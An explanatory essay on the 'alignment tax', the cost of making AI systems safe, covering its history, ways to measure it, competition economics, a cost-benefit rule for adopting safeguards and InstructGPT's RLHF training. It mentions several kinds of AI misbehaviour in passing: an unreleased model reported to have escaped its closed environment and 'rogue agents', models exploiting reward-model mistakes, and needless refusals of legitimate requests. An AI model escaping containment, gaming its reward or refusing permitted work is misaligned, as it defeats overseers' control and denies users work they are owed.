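# The Alignment Tax and Voluntary Adoption of AI Safety Measures

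## What the alignment tax is and how it is measured

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the extra cost of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system aligned, so that it behaves as its developers and users intend, compared with building the same system without that effort. The cost need not be money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where many alignment researchers publish, also includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance.

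The size of the tax matters because AI companies are free to leave out many safety measures. A common argument holds that they will voluntarily adopt measures that have no drawbacks or improve the product, and skip those that slow them down or make the product worse. Testing that argument requires figures for the burden each measure imposes, and these depend heavily on the comparison used.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything developers do between pretraining and release. It includes fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples that adapts the model to a purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of fine-tuning in which people compare the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind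 they rate higher. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, each of which uses computing power.

### Origin of the idea

The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, who proposed it as a claim about time. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* dates the proposal to 22 February 2017. Yudkowsky imagined two projects with the same ideas about how to make AI powerful and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He proposed that the careful project will normally need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the reckless project took two, and at least twelve if it took ten.

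Yudkowsky supported this mostly with examples from other kinds of engineering. He argued that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. A space probe needs exceptionally careful checking before launch because nobody can repair it afterward. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at about 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, had to keep their code smaller than that of large Linux projects and approve each element of it. Surgeons would work faster if they operated on large plants and were allowed to kill a tenth of them. Yudkowsky expected the same things to slow AI development: extra components for monitoring, longer testing, more people who must approve a change, and quick solutions that a careful team has to turn down.

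Some of these comparisons are more useful than others. A rocket that explodes delivers nothing, so its buyer would pay for much of that care anyway. Secure operating systems are a closer match for AI, since a less careful version would still be useful to somebody. The NASA figure is about money, whereas the proposition is about time, and the 50% is a judgement drawn from general experience of such projects. The proposition also concerns a superintelligence, so the delays that companies have reported for chatbots neither confirm nor refute it.

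The phrase "alignment tax" came two years later. Wiktionary traces it to a talk the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, with credit to Yudkowsky for the idea. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", which widened the idea from delay to any loss of competence or efficiency.

Christiano also distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can pay it, accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned, or researchers can reduce it. In the talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano described two ways to reduce it: developing kinds of AI that are easier to align, and finding ways to align existing algorithms without losing performance. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that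 part of AI policy work also fits this scheme, as work on society's ability to pay the tax.

How much either approach can achieve depends on where the tax lies between two extremes that LessWrong describes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so the choice is between unaligned AI and none. Most writers expect something in between, but that range is vast. In notes for a debate on the subject, Vivek Hebbar reserved the word "tax" for cases where several developers still compete and an aligned system needs between 1% more computing power and 100 times as much. If it needs 100 to 10^25 times as much, Hebbar would say that nobody has solved alignment yet. That seems a sensible place to stop using the word, since no developer could choose to use that much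 computing power.

### The choice of baseline

The tax is a difference between two systems, usually only one of which exists. Suppose a company's new coding assistant solves 70 of 100 test problems after safety training. The table shows the tax against four baselines, with invented scores.

| Baseline | Problems solved | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| The raw pretrained model | 55 | −15 |
| The company's product from last year | 62 | −8 |
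| The same model with all its other post-training, but no safety training | 73 | 3 |
| A rival's current product | 78 | 8 |

Every row describes the same assistant. Someone at the company could cite the first row to argue that safety has no alignment tax, or the last row to argue for dropping the safety training.

Researchers often use the raw pretrained model as the baseline because it is readily available. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a formula of this kind, in which the tax is the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus its score after safety training. But nobody sells a raw pretrained model as an assistant. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions as well as to refuse dangerous ones, so a comparison with the raw model combines both effects. Last year's product is an even worse baseline, because a year of unrelated improvements gets counted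 as an effect of the safety training.

Customers compare an AI product with its rivals. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) used the same comparison to sort proposals for safe AI by how well the resulting system would perform, what it would cost and how soon it would be ready, relative to competing systems. Christiano's earlier essay, *Desiderata for AI alignment*, set a stricter standard, that an aligned system should be as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. Christiano remarked that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, because one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that what matters is how much one gives up by doing so. Both comparisons suit questions about competition, but they are poor ways to estimate the alignment tax of a single safety measure, because a rival may be ahead for reasons unrelated to safety, such as better data or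 more chips.

The third row is the right one for that purpose, but it is the hardest to fill in, because somebody has to build and test the system without the safety measure. This is easy only when the measure can be switched on and off. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested such a measure in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). It was a prompt, text placed before each request to steer the model towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, so they could run the same programming tests with and without it. Smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did noticeably better.

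Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, argues that the tax has lacked a formal definition and proposes a geometric one that does not require the second system. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which one can treat as points in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in that space and that capabilities span a subspace of it. The tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability subspace. For a direction of length one, this equals the squared cosine of the angle between them. The rate is zero at a right angle, where training can change safety without affecting capabilities, a quarter at 60 degrees, and one when the safety direction lies wholly inside the subspace. Young also derives a scaling law in which one part of the tax shrinks towards zero as models grow, while another part, fixed by the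 structure of the data, remains. The definition explains why some safety training might not reduce capabilities. But it depends on the assumption about directions, and a developer would still have to translate the rate into sales or computing power.

### Leike's three taxes

In the winter of 2022–23, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. It divides the tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax, or time tax. The tax mattered to Leike because companies in a competitive market cannot bear a large one unless everyone has to.

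The performance tax is how much worse an aligned model does on a task than an unaligned baseline. The development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's first model trained with RLHF for general use, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that cost does not depend on the model's size, so its share could fall as models grow, although a company that spends more on a model also has reason to hire a larger alignment team.

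The time tax is the delay in turning a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. The steps of RLHF must be done in order: collecting prompts and sample answers, fine-tuning on them, collecting people's comparisons, training a second model to predict those comparisons, training the main model against its predictions, and evaluating the result. This took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of Leike's post, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse code and data. Leike doubted that this speedup would last, since the existing methods will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to judge.

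Leike proposed converting a performance loss into computing power. If an aligned model needs T% more computing power at inference to match the baseline's performance, the tax is T%. The model can use the extra power to produce several answers and keep the best. If a company must always take the better of two answers to match the baseline, it runs the model twice for each request, and the tax is 100%.

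In Leike's other example, the model needs the best of four answers, but only on a tenth of tasks. The total is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original computing power, so the tax is 30%. Leike multiplied four by 10% and got 40%, but a reader pointed out that the baseline would also have run once on those tasks. In general, if a share f of tasks needs k runs instead of one, the tax is f × (k − 1).

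By the same arithmetic, a very expensive safeguard can add relatively little to a developer's overall costs if it is rarely needed. Ozzie Gooen, in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), considers safety measures that multiply the cost of an action by 100 but apply to only one action in a thousand. The overall tax is 0.001 × 99, or just under 10%. This works only if the developer can identify in advance which actions need the safeguard, and Gooen's suggestions for doing so, such as confining critical work to a few closely vetted systems, remain untested.

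Whether a given percentage tax is acceptable also depends on the cost it applies to. Leike imagined using AI systems to do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%, which a company might well accept. Leike thought that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive on a product that customers buy by the word.

Converting the tax into computing power is useful because it puts quality and cost on one scale, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Three kinds of competitiveness* noted that developers can usually trade one for the other continuously. The conversion stops working when extra runs cannot recover the lost quality. For example, a model that refuses a legitimate request will probably refuse it four times out of four. Alignment training can also make a model's answers more alike. *The Alignment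 Tax* (2026), a study of how to detect when a model is unsure, drew ten answers to each question from an aligned model and found that on 40.0% of questions all ten were the same, judged by the words they shared. On those questions, picking the best of the ten gains nothing, and a common check for unreliable answers, which is to ask repeatedly and see whether the answers vary, did no better than chance.

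All three taxes can change as AI becomes more capable. Christiano's essay counted an alignment method as a success if its share of total resources falls towards zero as systems grow more powerful. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) plots the tax against capability. Some safety problems, such as making building materials fire-resistant, need little further work once engineers have found a solution, while others, such as computer security, need new work with every advance. Cotton-Barratt expects a typical curve to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level, and thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If that is right, low figures for present models are weak evidence about the tax during that later period, when it will matter most.

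### Negative taxes

A negative tax means that a safety measure improves the product, so a developer gains by adopting it. Askell and colleagues called this an alignment bonus and found an early example in the larger models they tested on programming. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that research should prioritize such measures, because even a developer who cares only about profit would have to use them to keep up with competitors.

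The replies to that post show that the size of the tax depends on the baseline. One reader pointed out that the training that turned the raw GPT-4 into a product taught it to respond to requests, which made it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and also to refuse dangerous ones, which made it safer and slightly less useful. The training as a whole had a negative tax, but the safety part could still have had a positive one. Another reader argued that if a company could have bought a larger improvement by spending the same sum on capabilities directly, the safety measure still had a cost. The poster replied that some alignment methods may turn out to be the cheapest way to gain a capability, which is possible but has to be shown for each method.

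A third reader distinguished the effect of alignment work on today's products from how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI, one powerful enough to remake society, than a dangerous one. Alignment work can improve today's products even if that difference in difficulty remains large. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022) presents a harsher version of the doubt, that RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning and that calling its costs a "tax" is a category error. This goes too far as an account of what companies adopt, since a measure can have a low alignment tax and be popular whether or not it would restrain a superintelligence. But it is a good reason not to treat improvements in a chatbot's performance as an answer to Yudkowsky's proposition.

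### What test scores leave out

Most published figures for the performance tax come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions, and the choice of benchmark can determine whether alignment appears to lower or raise performance. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compared models at two strengths of alignment. At the higher strength, the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, fell from 82.22 to 65.50 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but rose from 56.37 to 61.05 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. Averaging the two scores would understate the loss and hide the gain.

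The measured tax also depends on how performance is scored. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated human preferences and tested it on three narrow tasks. Performance stayed within 5 points of its starting level on extracting information, dropped slightly on writing structured data, and dropped severely on a routing task. If the scoring had not accounted for measurement artefacts, the study would have wrongly reported a general collapse. The results cover only one small model and easy preferences, but any single headline figure could mislead in the same way.

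Some papers use the term for something else. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), the tax is the skill in Chinese that a model loses while learning to translate Tibetan, which is unrelated to safety. In *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), it is the unintended shifts in a model's other values when training targets one value. Neither should be counted in an estimate of what a developer gives up for safety.

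Benchmarks also miss some parts of the alignment tax, most obviously lost customers. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike offered this as an example of a performance tax, but noted that the products differed in other ways, so the restrictions may explain only part of the gap. Alignment can also make a model more usable. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, for reasons that standard tests did not capture well.

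A company that publishes its safety tests may show rivals what its next model can do and show attackers where the model is weak. Testing can also add to a company's legal exposure, because a court or regulator can later demand a written finding that a model is dangerous, and a company that never ran the test has no such finding to hand over. These risks come far more from audits and published evaluations than from training methods, and a developer can face them even when the model's scores have not changed.

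## The argument that cost decides which safety measures spread

Researchers who develop alignment methods often assume that companies will reject those with a high alignment tax. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), warns that such techniques "might not see adoption" because the tax gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of its tax.

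Two other works supply most of the reasoning. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, explained how competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety. Leike applied similar reasoning to companies that sell access to language models, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Put together, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

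1. Developers compete, so each one loses something if it is slower, more expensive or less capable than its rivals.
2. Customers can switch cheaply, so a developer that falls behind loses them quickly.
3. Most of the harm that a safety measure prevents would have fallen on other people, so the developer gains little by preventing it.
4. Therefore, without a mandate, a developer adopts only the measures that cost it little.

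Leike gave a rough figure for how small the tax would need to be. If competitors start with equally capable pretrained models, customers who care about a task will move to whichever company's model does it best for the price. In such a market "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive", since being 10% more expensive could lose a company many customers in the long run. Leike did not offer sales figures to support this judgement about how customers behave.

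### Competition

Askell and colleagues describe a race in which each company wants to finish as high as possible. A company that cuts its spending on safety can develop faster, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut too. If they all do, they finish in about the same order as before, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, the winning system is barely worth having, even counting the customers, data and staff that come with being first.

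The strength of this pressure depends on how much a company gains by being first, and Askell and colleagues conceded that it may gain little. A company that enters a market later can use the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. Some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore presented their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast. They also noted that the race may have no end point. Companies that are only trying to stay ahead of each other have the same reason to hurry while the gaps between them are small, but a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

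A more recent objection is that competition can make companies spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot saves each agency money, but its mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice, reduce that saving. An agency can reduce the mistakes by paying for more safety training. Tsoy finds that the firms generally spend more on this training than would maximize the industry's joint profit, because a firm that lowers its own costs can take sales from the others.

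In Tsoy's equations, the amount of safety training data a firm aims for is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where b is the cost of the mistakes that more training could remove, β is how quickly extra data removes them, λ is the price of the data, and A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its own costs. Competition affects this amount through A. If β is 1 and five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each firm aims for about 1.5 times as much data as would maximize their joint profit. But each of the five aims for about 17% less than each of two firms would, because a firm with more rivals sells less and gains less from lowering its costs. The provider may also spend too little, since it has to bargain with the firms for a share of the benefit.

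These results do little to weaken the original argument, because Tsoy assumes that firms themselves bear the losses from accidents and that extra safety training never makes the language model less useful. The model also has only one provider, so the companies that build the most powerful models do not compete with each other, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The analysis therefore covers measures that have no performance tax and prevent losses to the firms that pay for them, which the original argument already implies companies will adopt. Other game-theoretic models have much more pessimistic results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, the United States and China rationally minimize the alignment tax for the sake of speed.

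Even a company without competitors has reasons to avoid an expensive measure. Leike pointed out that it would still earn less from a less capable model, have to pay for the alignment work, and lose revenue for each day it kept willing customers waiting. A monopolist could afford these costs more easily, but it would need some reason to accept them.

### Switching costs

There is little evidence that customers can easily switch between models. Leike asserted that switching costs are particularly low for models sold through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model, and concluded that these products are highly sensitive to performance taxes. That is plausible for a customer whose program sends text to one model and could as easily send it to another, but less plausible for a customer that has spent months testing prompts, connecting databases and training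 staff around a particular model.

Safety measures that delay a release would still put a developer at a disadvantage if customers found it hard to switch, however. Askell and colleagues list switching costs among the advantages of being first, because early customers tend to stay. A developer whose customers find it hard to leave can keep them with a somewhat worse model, but one that releases late may find that its rivals have already signed up the customers it wanted. Switching costs therefore make the performance tax less damaging and the time tax more damaging.

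Customers who can switch easily could also reward safety by moving to the safer product, but they would have to know which product that is. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves. People could wait to see which systems fail, but they would be exposed in the meantime, and some failures may be impossible to undo. Customers notice a slow answer or a needless refusal the same day, but they would hardly notice a slightly lower chance of a rare disaster.

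### Who bears the harm

Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the person who bought the car. Askell and colleagues use this example to explain why companies underinvest in safety when other people bear part of the harm, and they expect many AI harms to follow this pattern. A biased program for deciding who should stay in jail before trial harms the accused, but courts buy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of fake intimate images, where the harm falls on the people depicted. It adds that companies have the least incentive to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace.

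If a company can lose no more than it is able to pay, an accident that does $5 trillion of damage is financially no worse for a company worth $50 billion than one that does $50 billion. Askell and colleagues therefore expect companies to give too little weight to such extreme risks.

Askell and colleagues point out that if this reasoning applied everywhere, drug companies would race to the bottom on safety too, since they also profit from reaching the market early. Their most plausible explanation is that older industries bear more of the cost of their failures, through regulation, liability and customers' reactions. The third premise therefore depends on present institutions and could stop being true if those institutions change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear how far existing liability law will help, because harms are hard to trace to specific design choices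 and responsibility is spread over the developer, the companies that build on its model, and the users.

The premise also fits some measures much better than others. A filter that stops a customer-service chatbot from insulting people protects the developer's paying customers, whereas a safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon protects almost everyone on Earth, only a small fraction of whom are the developer's customers.

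### Motives other than profit

The argument assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues call this a worst case and do not find it plausible, since companies consist of people, many of whom care how their products affect others. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them more so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited.

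Good motives can therefore lead companies to accept the cost of some safety measures, but they have to keep accepting it. A company that delays its releases for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and if it loses enough, its caution affects fewer of the systems in use. The claim that cost decides which safety measures spread seems to describe a pressure on companies correctly, but it is too strong as an account of everything they do.

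### The practical conclusion

People who accept the argument usually conclude that lowering the cost of a safety measure through research will be enough to spread it, while measures that remain expensive need rules or agreements. This corresponds to Christiano's distinction between reducing the tax and paying it. The EA Forum's entry on the tax gives two examples of the second approach: persuading individual developers to accept the cost, and helping groups of them coordinate.

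Tice and colleagues had the first half of this conclusion in mind when they advised researchers to design safety techniques that fit into companies' existing training. Their own method, which adds invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, needs no new algorithms. But for even a technique that takes little extra work to spread, someone at each company has to hear of it, believe the results and show that they hold for models much larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones that Tice and colleagues trained.

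Rules help with expensive measures because part of the cost is losing customers to rivals that don't adopt them. Suppose a safeguard adds 10% to the price of every answer. A developer that adopts it alone pays for the extra computing power and loses customers to cheaper rivals. If every developer has to use it, each still pays for the computing power, but none loses customers to another over it.

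Agreements between companies could have a similar effect. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, suggests that AI companies test each other's models, share incident reports and exchange alignment methods, while still competing in other ways. Askell and colleagues say such cooperation is more likely to last if the companies trust each other and have a lot to gain if everyone cooperates, or a lot to lose if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when the others do not, and gains little by breaking the agreement itself. Sharing incident reports meets these last two conditions well. Holding back new models meets them poorly, because a company that broke the agreement could gain a lead over all the others.

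### A decision rule

The argument so far has mostly been about costs, but a company that weighs costs also weighs benefits. One can write the whole decision as a rule. A profit-seeking developer adopts a measure if

C < G + Δp × L + R

where

- C is the yearly cost of the measure, including any sales lost because the product is worse or late.
- G is the yearly gain from any improvement to the product.
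- Δp is the fall in the yearly probability of an accident.
- L is the loss that the developer itself would bear in that accident, including damage to its reputation.
- R is the yearly value of being known as a careful company and of avoiding new regulation.

R can be large. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a post on the EA Forum, cites Volvo, which for decades built its brand on advertisements for crumple zones and airbags. The right-hand side of the rule is the developer's private benefit, so harm to anyone else counts only if it affects the developer through a lawsuit, a lost customer or a new law.

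The following example uses invented figures. A developer spends $8 billion a year on computing power and fears an accident that would cost it $50 billion. One possible safeguard has an inference overhead of 20%, and the other has 1%. The 20% figure is also roughly what OpenAI reported for its new monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. For simplicity, G and R are zero, and both overheads apply to the whole $8 billion.

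| Overhead | Yearly cost | Fall in yearly chance of the accident | Value to the developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.6bn | 1 percentage point | $0.5bn | Reject |
| 20% | $1.6bn | 5 percentage points | $2.5bn | Adopt |
| 1% | $0.08bn | 1 percentage point | $0.5bn | Adopt |
| 1% | $0.08bn | 5 percentage points | $2.5bn | Adopt |

The tax is the same in the first two rows, but the decision changes. The 20% safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 3.2 percentage points, since 1.6 ÷ 50 = 0.032. The 1% safeguard needs to lower it by only 0.16 points, so the developer can adopt it even while quite unsure how well it works.

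Other changes to the figures show how the premise about harm to others affects the developer's decision. If the accident would also cost the public $450 billion, lowering its chance by one point is worth $5 billion to the developer and the public combined, about three times the price of the 20% safeguard. The developer still counts only its own $0.5 billion and rejects the safeguard. If instead the developer would go bankrupt after losing $20 billion, even a five-point reduction is worth only $1 billion to it, so it rejects the safeguard that it adopted in the second row.

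The rule's weak point is Δp. Nobody can measure whether a safeguard lowers the chance of a rare accident by one percentage point or five, so the decision depends on what the company's leaders believe, and Askell and colleagues worry that overconfident companies will invest too little. A frightening incident can change those beliefs quickly. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was running in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Neither made the safeguards cheaper. The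 rule can explain the decision as a rise in Δp or L, but a company whose staff were simply alarmed might have done the same.

Under this rule, a government can also encourage a measure without requiring it. It can raise L by making companies liable for more of the damage, or lower C with a subsidy. Tsoy finds that both fines for accidents and subsidies for safety work increase investment in safety. Fines also reduce the companies' profits, which might slow the adoption of AI, and subsidies cost the government money.

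### When a large tax is affordable

Leike used alignment research done by AI systems as an example of a case where a large tax would be affordable. If each new model requires a fixed amount of this research, a 1,000% tax raises the cost of the research only from 1% to 11% of the model's development budget.

Market competition affects this tax differently because the company is not selling its automated researcher, so it would not lose customers if a rival's could do the same work for less. Leike also thought that companies ought to share the results, since everyone benefits when AI is better aligned. If the goal is instead a single solution that would work for all later systems, the tax matters only if it makes the total cost more than humanity could raise in time. Leike concluded that a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for this kind of work.

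However, the 11% holds only if the tax does not grow much from one generation of models to the next, because otherwise the increases compound. Delay also matters, because if alignment research falls behind the growth of AI's capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike considered a very difficult coordination problem. And a company that spends the extra 10% of its budget on alignment has competitors that could spend the same share on making their models more capable. So competition still pushes developers to reduce this tax, though much less directly than it pushes them to lower the price of an answer.

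### What counts as voluntary

The argument is about measures that developers adopt voluntarily, so testing it requires a definition of voluntary adoption. Here, adoption is voluntary if no law, contract or government order requires it. This is a narrow legal definition, and some adoptions that meet it are not voluntary in the everyday sense.

A government request is one such case. If officials ask a company to delay a model's release and it agrees, the delay is voluntary by this definition, even if the company fears losing government business by refusing. That fear is part of R in the decision rule. If the officials can legally block the release and say they will, the request is effectively an order, and counting the delay as voluntary would be misleading.

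Measures that companies adopt to head off a threatened law are still voluntary, because the law does not yet require anything. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentions in its headline that Bernie Sanders, a US senator, was threatening action in the Senate. No law required OpenAI to slow down, but the timing does not show how much the senator's threat contributed and how much the incident did. The slowdown therefore does not prove that companies will accept large costs on their own, since they may do so only when legislators are watching.

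A safety measure can be voluntary before a developer signs a contract with a customer and obligatory afterward. For example, a hospital might refuse to buy an AI system unless the developer keeps a record of every answer. The developer is free to sign or not, so offering the records is voluntary, and the sale is part of G. Once it signs, it must keep the records for that hospital, but keeping them for all its other customers as well is voluntary.

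Companies' own safety policies are voluntary even when they sound like law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which calls for halting the development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until its safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI wrote that policy and can change it. Voluntary measures can also become legal requirements. Several companies published safety frameworks when no law required it, and California's SB 53 has since set transparency requirements for such frameworks. A framework published to comply with that law is not evidence of what the company would have done voluntarily.

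### Three readings of the claim

The claim that cost determines adoption can mean that low cost is sufficient for adoption, that it is necessary, or that cost is the best single predictor. Different evidence would refute each version.

A low-cost, well-known safety measure that several developers left unused for years would refute the claim that low cost is sufficient for adoption. The decision rule suggests that such measures exist. In the invented example, a safeguard with a 1% overhead that lowered the chance of the accident by only 0.1 percentage points would cost $0.08 billion and be worth $0.05 billion, so the developer would reject it despite its low cost. Finding a real case is harder, since a measure that looks cheap may carry a hidden cost, such as legal exposure. The method of Tice and colleagues could become a test, because low cost would not be sufficient if the method worked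 equally well on the largest models, at no greater cost, and companies still ignored it.

In its strict form, the argument is that developers never adopt an expensive safety measure unless someone forces them to. A single expensive measure adopted voluntarily refutes this, and OpenAI's pause in August 2026 appears to be one. A defender could reply that the pause was cheap compared with the losses OpenAI feared. That is a good defense of the rule that developers weigh costs against benefits, but it explains the pause by its benefits, which is inconsistent with the claim that the size of the tax decides the matter. Refuting the weaker claim that developers seldom adopt expensive measures voluntarily would take many counterexamples.

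The best-predictor reading is the most useful of the three, but it takes the most work to test. The test requires a list of safety measures, including ones that developers rejected, with estimates of each measure's cost and of other factors that might explain its adoption, such as private benefit, a recent accident or a threatened law. The reading is wrong if any of these other factors predicts adoption better than cost does.

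Whether cost matters more than benefit depends partly on how much each varies between measures. Suppose that ten measures cost between $10 million and $2 billion a year, while the private benefit of each is between $200 million and $300 million. A developer that weighs costs and benefits equally will then accept or reject nearly every measure because of its cost. If the benefits also range from $10 million to $2 billion, cost alone is much less useful for predicting which measures the developer will adopt.

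Any test of the claim that cost decides which safety measures spread, however the claim is read, needs an estimate of each measure's cost that does not depend on whether developers adopted it. Otherwise one can always explain a rejected measure by hidden costs and an adopted one by costs that were lower than they seemed, so no evidence could count against the claim.

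## Measures that improve the product: instruction tuning and RLHF

AI companies have adopted RLHF more widely than any other alignment method, and no law required it. Christiano and other researchers developed it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and later work applied it to summarizing text. OpenAI then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. This was instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model to follow requests instead of just continuing the text.

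Leike explained the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what would come next on a random web page. InstructGPT's answer was that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

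Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test, and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors made up prompts and wrote good answers to them, and also answered some prompts from OpenAI's customers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score.
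3. For about 31,000 prompts, the model from step 1 wrote new answers and the reward model scored them. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no human ratings.

The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

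A model trained only to maximize its score would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The third step therefore maximized the score minus a penalty, β × log(p/p₀), where p is the model's current probability of giving an answer and p₀ is its probability of giving that answer after step 1. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β.

### What it cost and what it gained

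Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, about 0.1% as much, and training it with the full method took 60, about 1.6%.

These computing figures leave out most of the development tax. Leike's guess of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost also includes researchers, contractors and software, so the final training run was probably a small part of the expense. The figures also leave out the time tax, which fell from nine months to about three.

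In return, OpenAI got a much better product. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

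The training also lowered the model's scores on several standard tests of question answering and on translation from French to English. To reduce these declines, the team mixed some of GPT-3's original pretraining text into the third step. This made the declines smaller on every test and raised one score above GPT-3's, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two tests of reading comprehension. Increasing the penalty β worked less well, because it lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores.

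Few of OpenAI's customers would have noticed these losses, because question answering and classification made up only about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. For these customers, the performance tax on benchmarks came with a large improvement in most of what they were paying for.

### Anthropic's alignment bonus

Anthropic found that the sign of the tax depends on the size of the model. Its first evidence came from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in which the steering prompt made small models worse at programming and large ones better. The prompt also slightly lowered scores at every model size on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A prompt is a very mild measure, so the researchers cautioned that stronger measures might reduce performance more.

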